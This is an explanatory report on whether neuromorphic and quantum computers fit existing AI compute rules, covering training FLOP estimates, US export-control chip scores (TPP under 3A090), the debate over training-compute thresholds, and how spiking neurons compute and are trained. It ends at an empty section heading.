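# Regulating Neuromorphic and Quantum Computing Systems and Software Used for AI Development

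## Background: AI training, export controls and two unusual kinds of computer

Neuromorphic chips and quantum computers compute differently from the graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips on which developers train almost all advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments already restrict trade in the most powerful of those conventional chips, choosing them by how much arithmetic they can do. Researchers and officials disagree about whether neuromorphic and quantum computers, and the software for them, need their own AI rules.

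### What a frontier training run does

A modern AI model is a neural network, which combines an input with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a step called the forward pass, it turns each token into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by large tables of weights (matrices) in many successive layers, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

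The arithmetic needed for training is easy to estimate in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the resulting rule of roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, plus a term for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. A model with a trillion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros).

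Runs of that size are no longer the largest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. There may be larger runs, since leading companies often do not disclose these figures.

To see what 10^26 FLOP means in hardware, take an AI accelerator, a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU, comes close to that at 990 trillion. No chip works at its peak all the time, because it spends part of the time waiting for data, and engineers call the share of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic its utilisation. At 40% utilisation the chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and one chip alone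 would need about 7,900 years. A developer who wants the model in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs

10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain number in that calculation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends it as a target, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a steady 21% in pretraining, the main phase of training, on NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs. At 21%, the example needs about 55,000 chips instead of 29,000. The B300 has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, though, so a developer using it at 21% utilisation would need about 24,500. All three estimates are in the tens of thousands.

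Those chips also have to work as one machine. Engineers split the model and the text among them, and the chips must exchange intermediate results in every cycle before the next can begin, so one slow connection can hold up the whole run. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, spreading a job across badly placed machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Apertus language models were trained on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. It reports that communication limited large runs more than the chips' peak speed did, and that the team had to retune several layers of software and change the model's set-up to keep about 80% scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes new communication software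 that Meta wrote for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. To train a frontier model, any rival kind of computer would have to match this communication between chips as well as their arithmetic.

### Two other kinds of computer

A conventional processor fetches data from a separate memory and works in step with a clock. A neuromorphic chip, whose design is inspired by the brain, keeps memory next to the circuits that compute and usually works only when a signal arrives. Many of these chips run spiking neural networks, whose units send each other brief pulses (spikes) instead of continuous numbers. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, explain that such a network carries information in the rate and timing of its spikes. It often learns by local rules, which change each connection according to the activity of the two units it joins, whereas ordinary training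 sends one overall error back through every layer. The main attraction of neuromorphic chips is their low energy use. Kashif and colleagues cite a measurement in which Intel's Loihi 2 chip recognised a handwritten digit using about 0.0025 millijoules, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs of similar accuracy, though reading digits is a very small task by the standards of current AI.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, tiny physical systems whose behaviour follows quantum mechanics. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Several qubits can also become entangled, which means that none of them can be fully described alone. Describing n entangled qubits takes 2^n numbers, or about 10^15 for 50 qubits. Measuring them, however, gives only n ordinary bits, whose values are random, with probabilities determined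 by those numbers. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel out and the right ones reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. The best known is factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of today's encrypted traffic. Qubits also make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits, the hardware units, into one error-corrected logical qubit. A fault-tolerant quantum computer is one that corrects its errors well enough to run very long calculations.

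### Export controls, and why they settled on hardware

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A government publishes these items in a control list. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, maintains the list and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Quantum computers are listed under 4A906, where the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. The related entries 4D906 and 4E906 cover software and technical knowledge. An exporter finds the item on the list, then checks whether the destination, buyer and intended use mean that the shipment needs a licence. Some shipments fall under an exception and need no application. For example, the bureau's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls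 on Advanced Technologies* (2024) created an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same items. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

For AI chips the official reason is what a buyer could train with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with a carve-out for US-owned companies. It also covers chips for data centres anywhere that would supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The bureau argues that such computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development and cyber-espionage. (Readers who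 look up the rule will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", wherever they expect "AI"; an executive order changed the term.)

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the first full explanation of why to control chips rather than AI models, although they credit T. Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. They compare computing power, or "compute", with the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers also need, and conclude that compute is the easiest to govern.

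Compute is a practical target for regulation partly because governments can find it. If a unit of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, 29,000 of these chips would draw about 37 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a building that uses that much power needs permits and a power supply. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A published algorithm can't be controlled this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, so regulators can set numerical limits on a chip's performance or on the total arithmetic used to train a model. Finally, very few firms make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the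 Dutch firm ASML builds.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the argument, including all four properties, and puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Because the brief cites Sastry and colleagues, it is better evidence of their influence than of their being right. They also list conditions that would make compute harder to govern. Algorithms need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small data centres.

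New kinds of hardware could have the same effect. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues judge quantum computing to be distant and poorly suited to training AI, and neuromorphic chips to be useful mainly for inference (running a model after training). They add that neuromorphic chips will probably still depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. If that is right, a government could still find these chips and withhold them, and few factories could make the advanced ones. The difficulties would start with measurement. However, the footnote dates from February 2024 and is only a few sentences in a long paper about something else.

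### Two worries, and an older motive

Kashif and colleagues develop the worry about measurement. Existing rules rely on counts of floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A spiking chip computes with events that have no one-to-one equivalent in FLOP, so Kashif and colleagues write that such rules "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips". A 2024 course project on the website of AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs introductory courses, had already raised a similar concern about both neuromorphic and quantum hardware.

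Their main evidence, a test of IBM's NorthPole chip, does not fully support the claim. NorthPole keeps its memory beside its computing circuits. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model of three billion parameters and produced about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as an H100 GPU. But the GPU was in its lowest-latency configuration, which uses it inefficiently because it handles one request at a time, while the NorthPole cards handled 28. The test also measured inference, whereas the AI Act's threshold is based on the computation used in training, so a chip that only runs finished models does not help anyone avoid it. The worry may still prove sound, but showing that would require a capable model trained on such hardware.

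The second worry is the opposite, that regulating too early could damage a young field. Kashif and colleagues share this worry too. They call the neuromorphic supply chain "juvenile", with small production runs and high design costs, and expect that requiring local production or certification would leave buyers with fewer suppliers and higher prices. A laboratory spin-off ordering one small batch cannot spread the cost of certification over millions of units, as a large chip company can. Sastry and colleagues had a similar danger in mind when they advised governments to leave small-scale and non-AI computing out of their controls, and to review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.

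When the United States added quantum computers to its export control list in September 2024, it softened the treatment of deemed exports so that foreign researchers in American laboratories could carry on working. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), that it did this to avoid disrupting ongoing research.

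The same announcement justifies the controls by military applications and national security, and never mentions AI. Similarly, in November 2021 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to eight Chinese technology organisations to keep American technology out of quantum work with military uses, citing the detection of stealth aircraft and submarines, and the breaking of encryption. The US Treasury's 2024 rule limiting investment abroad covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology together, but the official who presented it spoke of fighter jets and "code-breaking computer systems", ExecutiveGov reported. *Emerging risks at the interface of artificial intelligence and quantum computing* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds the same two fears throughout the policy debate on quantum computing: that someone will break today's encryption,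 and that a state will lose its technological lead to a rival. It also observes that AI policy and quantum policy have largely separate expert communities.

Rules that single out either kind of computer for its possible use in AI training are mostly still proposals. Kashif and colleagues want regulators to take chip architecture into account. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, suggests in *Compute capacity chokepoints offer a novel regulatory framework for AI* that regulation based on scarce inputs might also work for quantum supply chains, which have their own bottlenecks. Even specialists in AI hardware oversight tend to defer the question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of mechanisms that governments could build into or around AI chips, lists neuromorphic, quantum and optical computing among the topics it does not systematically address.

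## How rules on AI hardware measure computing power

Governments use two measures of computing power in their rules on AI. Export officials rate a chip by how much arithmetic it could do in one second. AI regulators add up the arithmetic a developer used to train a model. Both measures suit GPUs, whose work in AI is almost entirely multiplying and adding numbers, but neuromorphic and quantum processors do much less of this arithmetic, or none.

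### Rating a chip

The US control list covers advanced AI chips under ECCN 3A090. To find out whether a chip falls under that entry, an exporter works out its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

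MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip could perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, so it counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

A typical AI chip performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a count of operations alone would depend on which speed the manufacturer chose to advertise. TPP multiplies trillions of operations a second by bit length, so 600 trillion at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest.

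For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That speed relies on "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without it, the speed halves, according to a footnote on the datasheet. The export rule allows only the lower figure, for "dense" matrices, where the chip skips nothing. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, the chip is half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the score is the same.

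The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those with the three-dimensional transistors that modern factories produce. NVIDIA (2022) gives the H100's area as 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The entry combines the two measures in four tests, and a chip that meets any of them falls under the control:

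| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100 scores more than three times both main cut-offs in paragraph a. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, just above the 4,800 cut-off. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from all four tests unless they score at least 4,800.

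The density tests affect buyers who try to replace one large chip with several small ones. Three chips of 1,600 TPP each have the same total as one of 4,800, but paragraph a.2 covers them if each is smaller than about 270 square millimetres. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced these four tests in October 2023 to replace the original ones from 2022. The Bureau had learned that some chips the first rule did not cover could train AI models almost as well as those it covered.

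The cut-offs still stand, and the official change of wording from "AI" to "SI" does not affect them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, lists no change to them. The rule does use TPP in a new way, to limit remote computing for Chinese companies to a total of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had already moved to case-by-case licence decisions for China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H100. Memory bandwidth is how quickly data can reach the circuits that do the arithmetic, which TPP does not measure.

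The score is hard to verify even for ordinary chips. In its January 2025 "due diligence" rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, often cannot tell whether a design reaches the 3A090 cut-offs. The contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and a chip's speed is hard to judge from the file. A customer can also have another firm combine several chips in one package later.

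The Bureau therefore added a test based on how a foundry makes the chip. Foundries must presume that any logic chip they make at the "16/14 nanometer node" or finer, which includes all recent advanced chips, falls under 3A090.a. An approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to a lower score. The presumption also does not apply if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and the foundry or an approved packaging company attests to the count. The November 2026 rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer is based.

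### Counting a training run

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), developers above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. US Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Developers above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

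President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls his predecessor's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation from the last days of the Biden administration, also used 10^26, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

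A draft that China published in October 2026 uses 10^26 as one of its tests for which AI technology would need permission to be exported. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce invited comments on the draft until 15 November and requires exporters to register transfers in the meantime. Of these four thresholds, only the EU's is in force.

These measures all depend on what counts as an operation. The EU figure refers to floating-point operations, which work on numbers with a movable decimal point. But developers increasingly use quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, sometimes as plain integers. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) points out that the AI Act does not specify how to treat integer operations, which could leave a loophole for quantised models. She also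 criticises the American solution of counting integer and floating-point operations alike, because a model that works with less precise numbers usually performs worse for the same number of operations. The chip formula, TPP, avoids this problem by including the bit length, so an 8-bit operation has half the value of a 16-bit one, whereas a training threshold gives both the same weight.

Two honest developers could also report different totals for the same run. One might count the operations that the model's design requires, while the other might multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run. At the 21% utilisation that one team reported for NVIDIA's B300, the second total would be almost five times the first. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists, but they don't think the details are critical as long as the compute used in the largest runs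 grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold difference equals about fourteen months of growth. A regulator who wants a rough picture of the field can tolerate that difference more easily than a company near the legal threshold that needs to know whether the law applies to it.

The amount of compute counted also depends on when training is considered to end. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions or becomes good at a particular task. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most 14% among the large models they know of, and they note that other companies often fine-tune a model many times after its release. Recital 111 of the AI Act instead includes fine-tuning, and even the generation of synthetic training data,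 as long as it happens before deployment.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker's larger objection is that the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a worse one to how dangerous it is. Hooker cites a public leaderboard of open models, where the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% over two years. In another comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

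These examples compare models by size, but the thresholds count the operations used in training. A small model that beats a larger one did not necessarily take less computation to train. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training a 120-billion-parameter model on one trillion.

Hooker's argument is stronger for improvements that developers make after pretraining. Developers can let a model reason at length before it answers, pick the best of many attempts, or give it search tools. Heim and Koessler accept an estimate that such techniques can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets similar abilities with far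 less computation.

The case has become stronger since 2024, as developers have used more and more computation to run models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points to a test in which performance kept improving as the compute for each answer grew 10,000-fold. A model trained below the threshold could therefore match one trained above it by using more compute per answer. The paper adds that an older model given 100,000 times its usual compute might not be able to use most of it well. Regulators could add the computation used to run a model to the total, but whether the model exceeded the threshold would then depend on who was using it and how.

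Hooker also doubts that anyone can choose the right number. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. These laws are much less reliable for predicting particular abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and are often based on fewer than 100 models. The US order, for example, set a special limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that many without clearly being more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the special limit by keeping biological data below half of the total. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves each year to select the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures, which might include compute.

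Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, so they want it used only as a first filter. They think a company that exceeds a threshold should have to notify the government and examine its model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. As a first filter, compute has advantages that better indicators of risk lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it from outside, and it rises with the developer's budget, so a threshold spares small companies. Testing a model's abilities assesses risk more accurately, but it can't be done until the model exists.

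Other researchers take similar positions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. It adds that a badly placed threshold does little harm if crossing it only triggers a registration requirement.

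Using thresholds as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that they catch harmless models, but it does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody examines. Heim and Koessler suggest that other laws can deal with some of these, and that regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Yet a lower threshold catches more models, and the number above even a fixed threshold is growing. Hooker wrote in 2024 that no deployed model met the American criterion of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 has since used about five times that amount. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Thresholds still identify the largest developers, but they are a poor tool for finding everyone who has a dangerous model.

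### Spikes and quantum gates

Hooker grants that FLOP have a major advantage for regulators because the count stays the same whatever hardware a developer uses. This holds for GPUs and similar chips, which all carry out the same multiplications and additions, but not for quantum computers.

A quantum computer runs a series of gates, each of which changes the state of one or two qubits. A gate does not multiply two numbers of a given bit length, so the TPP formula does not apply to it. A regulator might try to convert gates into ordinary arithmetic, but the result depends on the method. The regulator could count each gate as one operation, or count the operations a conventional computer would need to simulate it. For a gate on one of 50 entangled qubits, a direct simulation updates all of the roughly 10^15 numbers that describe the qubits, at about 14 FLOP each. One gate then counts as 1.6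 × 10^16 FLOP, and a little over six billion gates would exceed the 10^26 threshold. With 60 qubits, a little over six million gates would exceed it.

Regulators could learn little about AI from either total. The simulation figure is enormous even for a circuit that computes nothing useful. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) avoided the conversion by giving quantum computers separate entries, with limits based on qubit counts and error rates.

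The ambiguity is easier to miss with spiking chips because they are closer to ordinary arithmetic. A spike is either present or absent, so the unit that receives it simply adds the connection's weight to a running total, without multiplying. For a chip that can deliver 10 trillion spikes a second over connections with 8-bit weights, the TPP is 2 × 10 × 8 = 160 if each delivery counts as a multiply-accumulate step, in which the chip multiplies the weight by one. On a strict reading, the TPP is zero because the chip never multiplies.

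Even 160 may understate the work the chip does. If only one unit in twenty fires at any moment, the chip handles a layer of the network with a twentieth of the additions that a dense calculation would need. On such a task it could keep up with a conventional chip that scores 3,200, which is above one of the cut-offs in 3A090. TPP excludes this saving, just as it excludes the H100's gain from skipping zeros. The comparison somewhat overstates the spiking chip's performance, because a spiking network may need several rounds of spikes to convey what a conventional one expresses in a single number.

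Training thresholds have similar problems. Read literally, the EU's figure excludes additions of integer weights, which the revoked American order would have counted. Heim and Koessler use the term "operations" to cover any kind, because they expect that AI training might one day move away from floating-point arithmetic. Regulators who adopt this broader term would still have to decide whether one spike counts as one operation. And if a chip keeps adjusting its connections while in use, there is no natural point to stop counting.

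Governments can change a performance formula that no longer suits the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a score for computers measured in millions of theoretical operations per second with one measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The change followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Both scores counted arithmetic, so the precedent is more useful for spiking chips than for quantum computers.

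The presumption for foundries needs no new formula to cover spiking chips. A foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the number that its process fits into a square millimetre, regardless of whether the transistors multiply matrices or pass on spikes. A large spiking chip from an advanced factory could therefore be presumed to fall under 3A090.a until someone attests to its score, which would first require deciding how to count a spike.

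## How neuromorphic chips compute, and what has been trained on them

Most neural networks that run on neuromorphic chips were trained on other machines, usually GPUs. The chips compute with all-or-nothing spikes, which keep energy use low but also make it difficult to train networks on them.

### One spiking neuron, step by step

The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a voltage that changes in discrete time steps. In the version that Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) give in *SpikingBrain*, the voltage of a neuron that has not just fired follows the rule

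v(t + 1) = λ × v(t) + x(t + 1)

Here λ is the fraction of the voltage that remains from one step to the next, and the rest leaks away. The input x is the sum of the weights of all connections that have just delivered a spike. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike down every outgoing connection, and its voltage drops, usually to zero.

Suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and the neuron has two incoming connections, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.3.

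| Step | Spike arriving on | Voltage | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | Voltage builds |
| 2 | none | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | Voltage leaks |
| 3 | B | 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.3 = 0.684 | Voltage builds |
| 4 | A | 0.8 × 0.684 + 0.6 = 1.147 | Neuron fires |
| 5 | none | 0 | Voltage has reset |

The neurons that receive the spike respond in step 5. A neuron whose connection has a weight of 0.5 gains 0.5 and may then fire. One whose connection has a weight of −0.4 loses 0.4 and becomes less likely to fire.

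Whether a neuron fires depends on the timing of the spikes as well as their number. If the same three spikes arrived five steps apart, the voltage would never exceed 0.76 and the neuron would not fire. Designers can use this by giving each connection its own delay. In *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025), delays raised one network's accuracy at recognising spoken commands from 44.5% to 71.4%.

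### Why idle neurons save energy

A neuromorphic chip does almost no work for a neuron that is silent, meaning it doesn't fire. *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* (Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that show how much computation this saves on Intel's first Loihi chip. The network in the experiment recognises handwritten digits with 400 input neurons, 400 neurons in a middle layer and 10 outputs. A conventional chip would use all 400 × 400 + 400 × 10 = 164,000 connections for every image. On Loihi, a typical image makes about 100 input neurons and 110 middle neurons fire, so the chip performs about 100 × 400 + 110 × 10 = 41,100 additions and no multiplications. It also avoids reading the weights of silent neurons from memory, which matters because moving numbers often takes more time and energy than calculating with them.

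*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal speedup from skipping zeros. If a fraction ρ of the units output zero, a chip that skips them runs 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as fast. That is about 4.2 times as fast when 76% of the units output zero, and no faster when none do.

Units in ordinary language models mostly use smooth functions that rarely output an exact zero, so nearly every weight takes part in every calculation. Engineers call this dense matrix work. An event-driven chip running such a model has to send a message for nearly every unit at every step and can skip almost nothing. Richter and colleagues put a gate before each layer to set small values to zero, and trained the model to work with these gates. This removed up to 76% of the multiply-accumulate steps with little loss of performance.

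GPUs gain much less from such zeros. Their circuits work in lockstep and read memory in long continuous blocks, so picking out scattered non-zero values can take longer than multiplying everything. GPUs instead reduce memory reads by reading a weight once and applying it to many inputs together. This saving is very large in training, which processes thousands of tokens at a time.

Both savings are hard to get at once. A chip can skip reading a weight only if the unit it belongs to is silent for every token in the batch. If each unit were silent 76% of the time, independently for each token, it would be silent for all of 16 tokens only about 1% of the time. Event-driven chips therefore have their greatest advantage when they process one input at a time, whereas frontier training processes many at once.

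### Digital, mixed-signal and non-spiking chips

Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital chip, so it calculates each neuron's voltage as a number. According to *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), one chip holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, the connections between neurons. Users can program how the neurons behave, and the spikes can carry whole numbers as well as a simple "on" signal. The largest Loihi 2 machine is Hala Point, which Intel installed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its size as 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips.

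Announcements of neuromorphic machines usually lead with the number of neurons, but the nearest equivalent of a model's parameters is the number of synapses. Hala Point has room for 128 billion synapses, about an eighth of the trillion active parameters in the earlier example of a frontier model. Such capacities are upper limits. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes how another team put the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 Loihi 2 chips, which have a nominal capacity of 1.4 billion synapses. The chips simulated a known wiring diagram and did not train the network.

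SpiNNaker2, another digital design, has 152 small general-purpose processors on each chip, according to *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2024). The processors exchange short messages, and software determines what a neuron does. The chip also has circuits for multiply-accumulate steps, so it can run conventional networks. An installation in Dresden has more than five million of these processors. The Darwin chips from Zhejiang University in China are also digital. In 2025 the university presented Darwin Monkey, a machine with 960 Darwin 3 chips and more than two billion neurons.

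Mixed-signal chips use a physical voltage instead of calculating one. In BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron is a small analogue circuit whose voltage builds up and leaks away, while digital wiring carries the spikes. (Kashif and colleagues also list SpiNNaker among mixed-signal systems, but its processors are digital.) The analogue approach is fast and uses little energy. In a comparison that Renner and colleagues compiled, BrainScaleS-2 took 0.048 milliseconds and 0.0084 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, with 96.9% accuracy. But no two analogue circuits behave exactly alike, so weights that work in a simulation may need adjusting for each chip.

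IBM's NorthPole is only loosely neuromorphic, because it does not spike. It performs ordinary multiplications on 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. It resembles the brain in where it keeps its memory. Each of its 256 cores has its own store, and together they hold 192 megabytes of weights and intermediate results. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip has 22 billion transistors on 800 square millimetres and is made in a 12-nanometre process. It is an inference chip, and IBM trains the models for it on other hardware.

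### Why spikes are hard to train

Ordinary training relies on gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a weight changed slightly. Gradients don't help in choosing better weights for a neuron that either fires or stays silent. In the example above, raising A's weight from 0.60 to 0.61 lifts the voltage in step 4 from 1.147 to 1.162, but the neuron fires exactly as before, so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. A tiny change makes a difference only at the threshold, where the output jumps and the gradient is infinite.

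The most common remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network uses real spikes in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats each neuron's output as if it changed gradually with its input. In Renner and colleagues' version, a neuron fires if its total input is at least 0.5. The backward pass treats the output as rising in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, so the gradient is 1 inside that range and 0 outside it. A neuron with an input of 0.4 does not fire, but if the error shows that it should have, the surrogate gradient still raises its weights. If the input is 1.3, the gradient is 0 and the neuron's weights do not change. Researchers normally run this method on GPUs, because the backward pass needs a record of what every neuron did at every time step.

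The timing of a spike does change smoothly, since a slightly larger weight brings the voltage to the threshold slightly sooner. An algorithm called EventProp uses these shifts to calculate exact gradients, as long as no spike appears or disappears. It too usually runs on GPUs. Researchers then copy the trained weights to the chip, often with little loss of accuracy. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* reports that a spoken-digit network scored 88.8% in the training software and 90.9% on Loihi 2, while a network for spoken commands went from 71.4% to 69.8%.

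Developers can instead train an ordinary network on GPUs and convert it to a spiking one. They round each unit's output to a whole number and represent that number with spikes. An output of 6 can become six spikes in a row, or the binary number 110, which takes two spikes over three time steps. Conversion gives spiking networks the benefits of conventional training, but finer rounding needs more time steps or more spikes, which reduces the energy saving.

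Local learning rules avoid the backward pass. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The chip can apply such a rule with the circuits it already has. But a connection deep inside a large network gets no specific information about how it contributed to the final error. Some rules partly remedy this. E-prop, for example, combines a short memory at each connection with an error signal that all connections share. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* reports that this method trained a recurrent spiking network, one whose neurons feed back into each other, from scratch to recognise spoken commands. Béna and colleagues suspect that E-prop may scale differently from backpropagation because it does not pass errors back through the layers.

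Hybrid training divides the work between a neuromorphic chip and a conventional computer. The chip runs the forward pass and outputs the times at which its neurons fired, and the computer calculates the gradients and sends back new weights. This suits mixed-signal chips especially well because the training adapts to the irregularities of each chip's circuits.

### Training on the chip itself

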